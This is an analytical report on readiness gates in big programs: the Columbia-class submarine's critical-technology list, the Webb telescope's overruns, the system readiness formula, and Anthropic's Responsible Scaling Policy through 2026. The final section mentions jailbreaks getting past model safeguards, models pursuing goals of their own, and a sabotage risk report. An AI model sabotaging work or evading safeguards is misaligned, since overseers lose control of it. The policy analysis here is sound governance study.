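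The *Kennedy* completed its acceptance trials in August 2026, and the Navy took "preliminary acceptance" on September 29, according to Seapower's *Navy Conducts Preliminary Acceptance of Future USS John F. Kennedy* (2026). The ship was then about 99 percent complete. According to Walsh's *The future aircraft carrier USS Kennedy is inching closer to being ready* (2026), the Navy plans to install the elevators in a different order on later ships, and the Trump administration is considering major changes to future carriers of the class.

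## Columbia-class submarines show the power of choosing what is assessed

The troubled equipment on the *Ford* at least had readiness scores, so outsiders could follow its progress for years. The US Navy finished its readiness assessment of the Columbia-class missile submarines in 2015 and scored only two critical technologies. The program passed Milestone B in January 2017 with a waiver for one of them. GAO thought the Navy should have listed four more technologies as critical.

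The Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines to replace 14 Ohio-class submarines. The new submarines will eventually carry up to 70 percent of the country's strategic nuclear capability, and GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017) put the cost of developing and buying them at $128 billion. The Ohio class starts to retire in 2027, and Navy officials say those submarines cannot serve longer than planned. The first Columbia therefore has to begin patrols in fiscal 2031, which left officials little room to withhold approval until the technology matured.

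### What the Navy listed and what it left out

One of the Navy's two critical technologies was a carbon dioxide removal unit, which has since worked on a submarine in service. The other was the "stern area system", whose details are secret. It was only at level 4, so it needed the waiver. The Navy had backups for two of the system's components, but a submarine using them would miss its requirements.

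The table shows this system and GAO's four additions. The propulsor does the job of a propeller.

| Technology | Readiness in 2017 | Treatment in the Navy's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stern area system | 4 | Critical |
| Integrated power system, including the electric drive | 6 | Considered but not critical |
| Propulsor and related stern parts | Below 7, with no final design | Considered but not critical |
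| Nuclear reactor | Below 7, with prototype work further along | Not examined |
| Missile compartment | Below 7, with prototype work further along | Not examined |

The reactor has to run for the submarine's entire 42.5-year life without refueling. Avoiding refueling shortens the midlife maintenance period, which is part of the reason 12 submarines can do the work of 14. If the reactor cannot run that long, the Navy will have to buy more submarines. But the assessment team did not assess the reactor, because it looked only at technologies that the Columbia program office managed, and a separate organization, Naval Reactors, was developing the reactor. Naval Reactors officials told GAO that they do not conduct readiness assessments and that they manage technical risk through their own process.

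### The electric drive under two definitions

In US submarines now in service, steam from the reactor spins a turbine, and a gear reduces the turbine's speed to suit the propulsor. In the Columbia class, the turbine generates electricity for a motor that turns the propulsor. The Navy had used electric drive before, on two now-retired attack submarines and some surface ships. But the two submarines had a different kind of motor, and the surface ships have no reactor.

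Electric drive is not new, so the Navy could defend leaving it off the list of critical technologies if only new technologies counted. But the drive belongs on the list if proven technologies in a new form or setting also count. The Navy's own definition did include new uses, and its team agreed that the drive was one, but the drive failed a different condition in the definition.

| Definition | Condition | Does the drive meet it? |
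|---|---|---|
| Navy (all three required) | It is a "technology development effort" | No |
| | The submarine needs it to meet requirements, or the program needs it to meet cost and schedule goals | Yes |
| | It is new and unproven, or used in a new and unproven way or setting | Yes |
| GAO (either is enough) | It is new, and the submarine needs it to perform as required | Yes |
| | It poses a major risk to cost, schedule or performance | Yes |

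The Navy never defined "technology development effort". The program office said the condition came from a 2011 Department of Defense memorandum, which told assessors to consider technology maturity, not "engineering and integration risk". GAO found that the same memorandum also told programs to use the Department's broader definition of a critical technology. In its reply to GAO, the Department maintained that all four of GAO's additions were "engineering and integration efforts".

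The Department had some grounds for the distinction. Naval Reactors had worked on this type of motor for 20 years and had tested a smaller version, so the principle was not in doubt. But going from level 5 to level 7 is largely engineering, so assessors who leave it out miss most of what a readiness gate is meant to check.

The Navy had already run into similar trouble with the electric drive on its Zumwalt-class destroyers. It tested only half of that system on land, and GAO reported that performance problems appeared only when the crew ran the whole system at full power on the ship. For the Columbia class, the Navy planned to test a full-size system at full power on land, which GAO expected to prevent similar problems.

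### The propulsor and the hull

The two sides did disagree about new uses of old technology in the case of the propulsor. The Department put it at level 9 because Virginia-class attack submarines used the same technology. GAO answered that technology mature on a Virginia was new on a Columbia, whose propulsor would differ in size, weight and rotation speed. The Navy was still comparing two designs at the time.

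GAO has the better argument, because a readiness score applies only to a particular use. Other program office documents described the propulsor's performance as a technology development effort, although the assessment team had decided it was not one.

The Department also objected that GAO's criteria would make almost every system on a submarine critical, "including the hull". This is a fair criticism of GAO's second condition, because any large part of a submarine can threaten the schedule, even if its technology is old. The missile compartment qualified only under that condition. The electric drive, the reactor and the propulsor also qualified as new technology, so the objection does not justify leaving them out. In its 2020 guide, GAO no longer treats risk alone as enough to make a technology critical.

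### What happens to a technology that is left off

A technology that is not on the list gets no score, so the program does not have to show that the technology has reached level 6 or ask for a waiver if it has not. This probably made no difference for the electric drive, because Naval Reactors officials put it at level 6, which would have satisfied the law. The omission is more likely to have mattered for the propulsor. GAO wrote that the propulsor would earn a 6 or 7 once the Navy had tested a production-representative prototype, and the Navy had not done so.

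If the propulsor had been on the list, the program would probably have needed a second waiver. The Department had just granted one for a system at level 4, so it would most likely have granted another. Listing all the technologies might not have stopped the program, but Congress would have learned more about the risks. A waiver at that time required an explanation to Congress and a review of the program by the decision authority at least once a year until it complied. Congress had no such assurance about the technologies the Navy left out.

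The Milestone B certification was also the only report on technology that the law required before the Navy asked for money to build the first submarine. The next report was due after a review in May 2020, but GAO expected the Navy to request another $8.7 billion in February 2020. GAO drafted a suggestion that Congress require earlier reports, then withdrew it because Congress had passed such a requirement in December 2017.

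An unlisted technology does not need a formal maturation plan either, but the Navy still tracked three of GAO's four additions, all except the reactor, as "key technical efforts" with plans to reduce their risks. The engineers knew about the problems, and the omission mainly affected the people who were supposed to oversee and pay for the program. GAO also thought the cost estimate allowed too little for these risks. The Navy itself estimated a 45 percent chance that the program would stay within $128 billion.

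### Why the first submarine is late

Some of the disputed technologies did have problems. In February 2017, Naval Reactors found a manufacturing defect in the first full-size motor meant for the land tests. The repair was expected to take up to nine months, so Naval Reactors planned to start testing with a smaller motor. The first phase of the propulsor's design finished a year late, which delayed large-scale tests. In June 2020, GAO noted that the Navy had considered the reactor mature since 2018 but that "several other technologies we previously identified as critical remain immature", according to Defense Daily's *GAO Outlines Columbia Technology And Schedule Issues*.

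In 2017, GAO worried mainly that immature technology would disrupt the design. The Navy planned to finish 83 percent of the detailed design before construction, compared with 43 percent for the Virginia class. But designers were using placeholder figures for the drive, the reactor and the stern, so they risked the same kind of rework as on the *Ford*. Designers of the earlier *Seawolf* submarine had to redo part of it when the combat system did not fit its allotted space. Navy officials replied that they had already settled every feature of the propulsor that could affect the rest of the submarine.

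The design did fall behind, but mostly because of the shipbuilder's tools, according to accounts of the delay. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2019) warned that the builder, Electric Boat, might struggle to complete 83 percent of the design with new design software. Defense Daily reported that problems with that software threatened the schedule by January 2021. The shipbuilders were still late with work instructions for the yards in February 2022.

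By November 2022, the first submarine had one of its six planned months of spare time left. Much of the loss came from bad welds by a supplier, BWX Technologies, on a dozen missile tubes, according to Defense Daily. A technology readiness score would probably not have revealed the problem, even though GAO's longer list included the missile compartment, which contains the tubes. Similar tubes had worked on the Ohio class for decades, but GAO had pointed out in 2017 that nobody had made any since the early 1990s. The doubt was whether industry could still make them well, which the Department assesses on a separate scale, manufacturing readiness levels.

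In January 2023, GAO attributed the delays to problems with design, materials and quality. According to GAO, the Navy estimated in April 2024 that the first submarine would arrive 12 to 16 months late, based on construction progress. By July 2025, it was at least 18 months behind its contract date.

The program now expects delivery in March 2029. To recover time, the shipbuilders moved all major sections to Electric Boat's yard in Groton, Connecticut, where more workers were available. Electric Boat thinks this will bring delivery forward by more than a year. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO wrote that the builders had not yet shown the consistent improvement this would require. Program officials told GAO that the cost increases reported that year came mainly from the shipbuilders' performance and test planning. GAO did not mention the electric drive, the propulsor or the reactor in its account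 of the program.

The original schedule was also very short. The table gives the building times of earlier lead submarines in months. A different yard built each of the first two Virginias.

| Submarine | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *Ohio* | 57 | 88 |
| *Seawolf* | 67 | 92 |
| First *Virginia* | 84 | 88 |
| Second *Virginia* | 84 | 96 |
| *Columbia* | 84 | Not finished |

The Navy allowed as much time for the *Columbia* as it had for the much smaller *Virginia*, and none of the earlier submarines had met its schedule. The *Columbia* would probably have been late even if every technology had been at level 7 in 2017. Its lateness is therefore poor evidence that the Navy's short list did harm. It is equally poor evidence that the list was sound, because a long shipyard delay gives late equipment more time to arrive and can hide its lateness.

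### Safeguards for choosing critical technologies

The Department of Defense's 2023 guidebook explicitly counts new applications of existing technology, which would cover the electric drive. The program manager proposes a list for each competing design, then independent experts and the Department's research chief recommend additions or deletions. There is no limit on the number of technologies on a list.

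Independent review may not be enough. The Department called the Columbia assessment team an independent panel, but GAO found that it consisted of Navy program management and technical staff. The Navy's chief engineer and the Department's research office then reviewed the list of critical technologies and agreed with it. Reviewers who accept a narrow definition will usually accept the resulting short list. Someone outside the program should therefore define "critical technology" before anyone draws up the list. Under the 2023 guidebook, the program manager still gives the experts their criteria for identifying critical technologies.

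GAO's 2020 guide uses the Columbia class as a cautionary example. The guide asks teams to record why they exclude a technology. Because the Navy's team had recorded its reasons for excluding the electric drive, GAO could see that the decision rested on one undefined phrase. If team members disagree about a technology, the leader decides, but the report includes the other view. The team should also start from the whole submarine rather than the parts that one office manages, or it may never consider something like the reactor.

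GAO also suggests naming "watch items," which are not critical technologies but could cause serious trouble later. This partly answers the Department's objection about the hull, because officials could monitor the missile compartment without giving it a readiness score.

The Department's guidebook is advisory. A program that undergoes an independent technical risk assessment doesn't have to write a separate readiness report, but it must still document the maturity of its critical technologies. In those programs, the risk assessors would need to record the reasons for each exclusion.

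## The James Webb Space Telescope had mature technology and still overran

Future Combat Systems, the *Ford* and the *Columbia* went ahead with immature technology, but NASA's James Webb Space Telescope met the standard they missed. In April 2007, more than a year before full development began, an independent team confirmed that all ten of its new technologies were at level 6. The telescope still cost nearly twice its baseline budget and launched seven and a half years late. Reviewers first blamed poor budgeting, and later blamed mistakes in assembly and testing.

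Webb observes infrared light from a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, too far for astronauts to repair it. Its own warmth would swamp the faint light it collects, so a large folding sunshield keeps the mirror and instruments extremely cold.

### NASA's rule and Webb's ten technologies

NASA's counterpart to Milestone B is a decision by senior officials to let a project move from preliminary design into final design and construction. Officials also set the project's cost and schedule baselines at this point, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). Under NASA policy, critical technologies should reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, shortly before the decision. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) found that nine of the 11 projects that reported critical technologies in 2024 said they had met this standard.

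Webb's managers aimed to meet it early. The telescope's deputy program manager, Decker (2008), says in *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum* that they had seen other NASA programs carry immature technology into development, which added cost and delay. In 2006 NASA postponed the start of full development from January 2007 to July 2008, but the managers kept the original date for the technology review.

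The table lists the ten technologies, based on Decker's descriptions. Temperatures are in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero.

| Technology | What was new about it |
|---|---|
| Near-infrared detectors | Larger and less noisy than existing ones |
| Signal-processing chip | Digitizes signals next to the cold detectors, so they don't have to cross four meters of cable in analog form |
| Mid-infrared detectors | 16 times as many pixels as those on the earlier Spitzer telescope |
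| Cooler for the mid-infrared instrument | Cools to about 6 K at a distance of 10 meters or more from its compressors |
| Microshutters | Tiny doors that let one instrument analyze up to 100 objects at once |
| Heat switch | Connects the instruments to a radiator or disconnects them, over a wide range of temperatures |
| Sunshield membrane | A coated plastic film that reflects heat and does not build up electric charge |
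| Mirror-alignment software | Uses camera images to line up the mirror's 18 segments |
| Primary mirror | 6.5 meters wide, made in segments, and sharp at temperatures below 50 K |
| Mirror support structure | A large composite frame that keeps its shape in extreme cold |

Engineers tested substantial prototypes. They subjected a complete mirror segment to launch forces, ran the alignment software on a working one-sixth-scale telescope, and chilled a section of the support structure. From 1999, NASA had also paid competing companies to develop mirrors, so it could compare glass with beryllium before choosing beryllium in 2003.

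The cooler was the least certain of the ten technologies. Similar coolers were already at level 9, but only for temperatures of 50 to 80 K, and reaching 6 K is much harder. Decker wrote that the review team's April report confirmed level 6 for every technology. But Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, wrote in *NASA Review Board Validates New Technologies* that nine had reached level 6 at the January review and that the cooler would need several more months. The cooler may have reached level 6 by April, or the review team may have been a little generous.

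The list also left out the machinery that had to unfold and tighten the sunshield's five layers in space, though it included the film they were made of. The review board that examined Webb in 2018 considered this unfolding the riskiest event after launch. As with the *Columbia*, the result of the assessment depended partly on what the assessors counted as part of a technology.

### How far it overran

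| Date | Life-cycle cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 baseline | About $5 billion | Planned for June 2014 |
| 2011 revision | About $8.8 billion | Planned for October 2018 |
| June 2018 revision | $9.66 billion | Planned for March 2021 |
| Outcome | About $9.7 billion | December 25, 2021 |

Webb's overrun also hurt other projects. GAO put the growth in Webb's development cost alone at $4.4 billion and called it a main reason NASA's major projects performed poorly as a group. While Webb's costs were rising, the White House proposed canceling NASA's next large space telescope, Roman, three years in a row.

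Roman missed the level 6 standard, because the last of its nine critical technologies matured more than two years after its preliminary design review. Yet in 2024 its managers expected to exceed the development budget by a little over 12 percent, a far smaller overrun than Webb's. Two telescopes are too few to establish the rule's value, but they show that factors other than technology readiness also affect cost.

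### The 2010 panel blamed the budget

An independent panel led by John Casani, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concluded in 2010 that Webb's problems came from budgeting and program management, not technical performance. The budget NASA approved in 2008 did not cover all the work the project team already knew it had to do, and its reserves were too small. When money ran short, managers postponed work, which made it more expensive. The panel estimated that Webb would cost at least $6.5 billion and could not launch before September 2015.

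NASA had good evidence that Webb's technologies worked, but it set a cost baseline that was too low for building, integrating and testing them. A readiness assessment could not have corrected the baseline, because assessors score the technology and do not check the budget. A good technical result could even make officials less suspicious of an optimistic estimate, although nobody has shown that this happened with Webb.

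### The 2018 board blamed workmanship and integration

By 2018 the telescope and its instruments had passed extensive tests. Most of the remaining trouble was in the spacecraft and sunshield. The independent review board's report, which NASA (2018) released with its reply, describes three mistakes:

- Workers cleaned valves in the propulsion system with a solvent that nobody had checked with the manufacturer. They had to remove the valves, repair or replace them, and put them back.
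- A technician wired a test incorrectly and sent too much voltage through pressure sensors. The inspector took the technician's word that the wiring was right.
- Workers tightened the nuts on the sunshield covers only until they were flush with the bolts, so that the bolts would not snag the film. This stopped the nuts from locking, and pieces came loose when engineers blasted the spacecraft with sound to imitate a launch.

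The board estimated that, without the loose nuts, the project would have had a 70 percent chance of being ready to launch by August 1, 2020. The loose nuts pushed the date for that same level of confidence to March 7, 2021. The project was spending $34.7 million a month, so a delay of about seven months would cost roughly $250 million.

The same spending rate explains the board's figure for the whole delay. Moving the launch from October 2018 to March 2021 added 29 months, which at $34.7 million a month comes to about $1 billion. Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021* reported that the board's chairman, Tom Young, attributed the delay to human errors, undetected faults, inexperience with things like the sunshield, excessive optimism and the system's complexity.

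The sunshield had problems too. It tore during tests, it snagged, and its first practice unfolding took longer than planned. A readiness score for the whole folding mechanism might have drawn attention to these problems sooner. But nobody could have predicted from the score for a valve or a pressure sensor that someone would use the wrong solvent or misread a wiring instruction.

The board also found that monthly project reports were mostly consistent, but that summaries for more senior officials could be read as playing down the problems. Some summaries used yellow to mean a "minor issue", although NASA's reviewers normally use it for a problem that could compromise the project. Officials who decide whether a project may continue need accurate reports both at the gate and after it.

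### What the early work achieved

The technologies worked. The 2018 board reported that tests of the complete telescope and its instruments, which contained nearly all the technologies on the 2007 list, had revealed no performance problems. After launch, the sunshield unfolded, the software aligned the mirror segments, and the telescope produced sharper images than NASA had required. It began regular scientific work in July 2022.

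This is a real success for a telescope that nobody could repair. If the mirror or detectors had still been immature when engineers designed the rest of Webb around them, the project would probably also have suffered the kind of redesign that hurt the *Ford*. We can't know how much money the early work saved, because there is no version of Webb built with immature parts to compare it with. The case is much better evidence that a readiness gate protects against technical failure than that it controls cost.

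### What a readiness score leaves out

Webb's technologies received their scores separately. According to NASA's systems engineering guidance in *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a unit made of high-scoring parts has a lower score than the parts if nobody has ever joined them, and engineers have to judge how much lower. By this reasoning, the complete telescope was below level 6 in 2007, even though each technology on the list had reached it.

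NASA checks integration later, in a system integration review held before assembly. Under NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, this review examines whether the parts, facilities, staff and procedures are ready. But by then the agency has already committed to a budget and a launch date.

A score also doesn't measure how hard the next step will be. NASA's guidance calls for a separate estimate of that difficulty, but the final assessment before the preliminary design review covers only maturity. Officials at the gate therefore get a current account of what engineers have demonstrated but may have to rely on older estimates of the remaining work. On Webb, for example, the flight version of the cooler's compressor arrived more than a year late, even though the prototype had passed years earlier.

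The third omission is whether manufacturers can make the product reliably. The Department of Defense assesses this with ten manufacturing readiness levels, which range from early studies of how to make a product to efficient full-rate production. They cover areas including materials, tooling, the workforce and process control. The faulty missile tubes for the *Columbia* were a manufacturing problem.

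Manufacturing levels suit a missile or a vehicle better than a single telescope, whose builders have no production run to practice on. NASA's production readiness review is for projects that make several units, typically more than three. An assessment of Webb's work procedures and inspections could still have helped, because the board traced the solvent and wiring mistakes to poorly written procedures.

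People who use readiness levels complain of similar gaps. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar interviewed employees of seven organizations and studied the guidelines that such organizations follow. They identified 15 difficulties in three groups: the complexity of systems, planning and review, and the validity of the assessments. Even NASA, which invented the scale, has had trouble with validity. An internal review that began in 2014 found that the definitions were scattered over several documents and that people could interpret them differently (NASA, 2023).

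### A single score for the whole system

*Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) sets out a scale for the connections between technologies, intended to fill the largest gap. At level 1, engineers have identified an interface between two technologies. At level 3, the two are compatible enough to work together in an orderly way. At level 5, engineers can control the connection, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions.

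Sauser's group also combined these scores with technology readiness levels to produce a system readiness level. The formula first gives each component *i* a score:

SRLᵢ = (1 ÷ *n*ᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ ÷ 9) × (TRLⱼ ÷ 9)

Here IRLᵢⱼ is the integration level between components *i* and *j*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of connections that component *i* has. Each component counts as connected to itself at level 9, and pairs with no direct connection score 0. Dividing by 9 makes the maximum score 1. The system's score is the average of the component scores.

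A hypothetical telescope has a camera, a cooler and a sunshield, all at technology readiness level 6. The camera connects to the cooler and the sunshield, which do not connect to each other.

| Integration level | Camera | Cooler | Sunshield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Cooler | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Sunshield | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The component scores follow from the rows of this matrix:

| Component | Calculation | Score |
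|---|---|---|
| Camera | (9 × 6 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 6) ÷ 81 ÷ 3 | 0.42 |
| Cooler | (5 × 6 + 9 × 6) ÷ 81 ÷ 2 | 0.52 |
| Sunshield | (3 × 6 + 9 × 6) ÷ 81 ÷ 2 | 0.44 |
| Whole system | (0.42 + 0.52 + 0.44) ÷ 3 | 0.46 |

If every connection were at level 9, the system would score 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. Its score is lower because some connections are weak, which the three technology scores do not show. The formula is attractive because it accounts for these weaknesses, whereas a telescope like this one would pass a level 6 gate with no warning that its camera and sunshield barely work together.

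Both scales are ordinal, so multiplying and adding their scores has no defined meaning. Kujawski (2013) made this objection in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* and complained that several major defense programs had adopted the formula without enough scrutiny of its mathematics or realism.

Suppose the invented telescope has a rival design with the same three technologies, but with both connections at integration level 4. Both designs score 0.46. Relabeling integration level 5 as "5.5" keeps the levels in the same order, but it raises the original design's score to 0.47 and puts it ahead. Relabeling level 3 as "2.5" instead lowers the original's score to 0.45 and puts it behind. A manager cannot use the formula to decide which design is readier, because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

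It also lets a strong connection make up for a weak one. A design with connections at levels 7 and 1 also scores 0.46, although its engineers have done nothing on the second connection except identify the interface. Averaging technology readiness levels at Milestone B has the same fault.

Defenders of the formula have replied that engineers already accept similar calculations, such as the risk priority number and the analytic hierarchy process, but neither example helps their case much. The risk priority number, which multiplies ratings for how severe a failure would be, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, has the same defect, and critics have attacked it for that reason. The analytic hierarchy process turns a decision-maker's judgments into numerical weights, but it asks people to compare options in pairs and say how strongly they prefer one to the other, which supplies information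 about distances that readiness levels lack.

The case for using the number informally is stronger. A manager who calculates it every few months may notice that integration has stalled, and filling in the matrix makes engineers list every connection. Neither use requires a precise score, but a gate does, because officials have to choose a cutoff and a program just below it could pass after a change of labels.

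Officials can include integration in a gate without the formula by requiring every critical technology to reach level 6 and every important connection to reach a chosen integration level. The invented telescope would then fail if the required integration level were 4 or higher, and its managers would know that the connection between the camera and the sunshield was the reason. Relabeling the levels would not change the result. The rule would be harder to meet, since engineers often cannot test a connection until they have built both sides of it, and on a telescope like Webb much of that work happens after the preliminary design review.

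## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied training and release to capability thresholds

The gates described so far hold back a technology until it works well enough. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, designed its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to hold back a model if the protections around it were too weak for its dangerous abilities. The policy was the first safety framework of this kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

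For more than two years, the policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Nine months later it determined that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but by then the policy did not require it to stop.

### How the gate worked from 2023 to 2025

The policy set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its early models needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause training or release until they were. The company left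 ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was hard to specify safeguards for models still several generations away.

One threshold, for example, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

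Anthropic first had to test the model. From October 2024, it had to run a full round of tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. Testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and to estimate how much further research might soon add to them.

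The staff then collected the evidence in a capability report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it showed that the model was far enough from the threshold, relying mainly on evidence from their own staff. If they went ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but neither body had to approve the decision.

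If the officers could not conclude that a model was below the threshold, the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who could use the model and how, filters that checked requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to any new jailbreak (a way of tricking the model past its safeguards). It also planned to protect the model's weights by requiring more than one person to approve access to them.

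In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of the capability tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is, but Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

### Why Claude Opus 4 got stricter safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had reached the weapons threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

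The same evidence would have let Anthropic release the model with ASL-2 safeguards if the rule had required proof of danger. Anthropic's original policy had named tests in advance. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company concluded that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. From October 2024, it required a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the weaker safeguards, and uncertainty led to more protection.

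Anthropic could still change the safeguards it had to meet. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it changed the ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing shows how easily a developer can change its own standard shortly before having to comply.

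The reversed burden of proof becomes harder to meet as models improve. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If a developer has to prove safety and the tests are inconclusive, every new model will need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic could implement the ASL-3 safeguards, but if it could not build those for the next level, the same rule would have required it to stop, even without evidence that its model was dangerous.

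Anthropic's 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This document had to identify the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and dropped the threshold.

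### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved many of the stricter requirements to the industry-wide group.

| Subject | Until February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release | No general commitment to pause |
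| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Argument that risks are under control at the AI research threshold | Required | Recommended for the industry |

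Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with a promise to tell the public more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making sure models do what people intend). Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, how well the safeguards work, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report must include some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

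The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the decision to proceed depends largely on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. An independent reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the AI research threshold, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

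Anthropic kept a commitment to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |

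Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor. If one rival is about to build an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all safe, so it has no duty to delay. A close race is also when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Even in those two situations, Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether a commitment applies.

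A third commitment requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Anthropic need not delay anything in the meantime.

### The case for dropping the pause, and the case against

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that one company could not meet some of the highest security standards on its own. RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the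 purpose of the policy.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. Its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic found that unclear test results made a weak case for stronger action, and the US government became more concerned with competition and growth.

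Williams and Freund add another argument for the change, which is that Anthropic had a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold when crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

They still worried about losing the pause commitment. Under it, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a public promise and brought scrutiny, possibly from regulators. A pause would have shown governments that a leading developer considered the danger serious. Reporting that the risk is too high but that the company will continue anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

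The old commitment always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression, and that some people have lost trust in the company as a result.

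After closer study, they viewed the new policy more favorably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little to the overall risk, even if those models added a lot.

That argument is persuasive about honesty, but it does not show that the replacement had to be so weak. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval to release its most capable models. Neither would have required it to fall behind. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

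The critic Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

### The next four versions

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and none of the revisions restored the pause commitment.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Measures the AI research threshold by the pace of AI progress, which is different from researchers' productivity; makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
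| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the trust demand an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as the ability to replace scarce experts |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown in research; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

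Version 3.2 made the outside check somewhat stronger, because the trust can now ask for a review the company would not otherwise need. Version 3.4 left fewer employees able to notice that a public report was misleading, although Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.4 still appeared to be the latest version in mid-November.

### What the Risk Reports revealed

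Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and wording of a survey about how people used the model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

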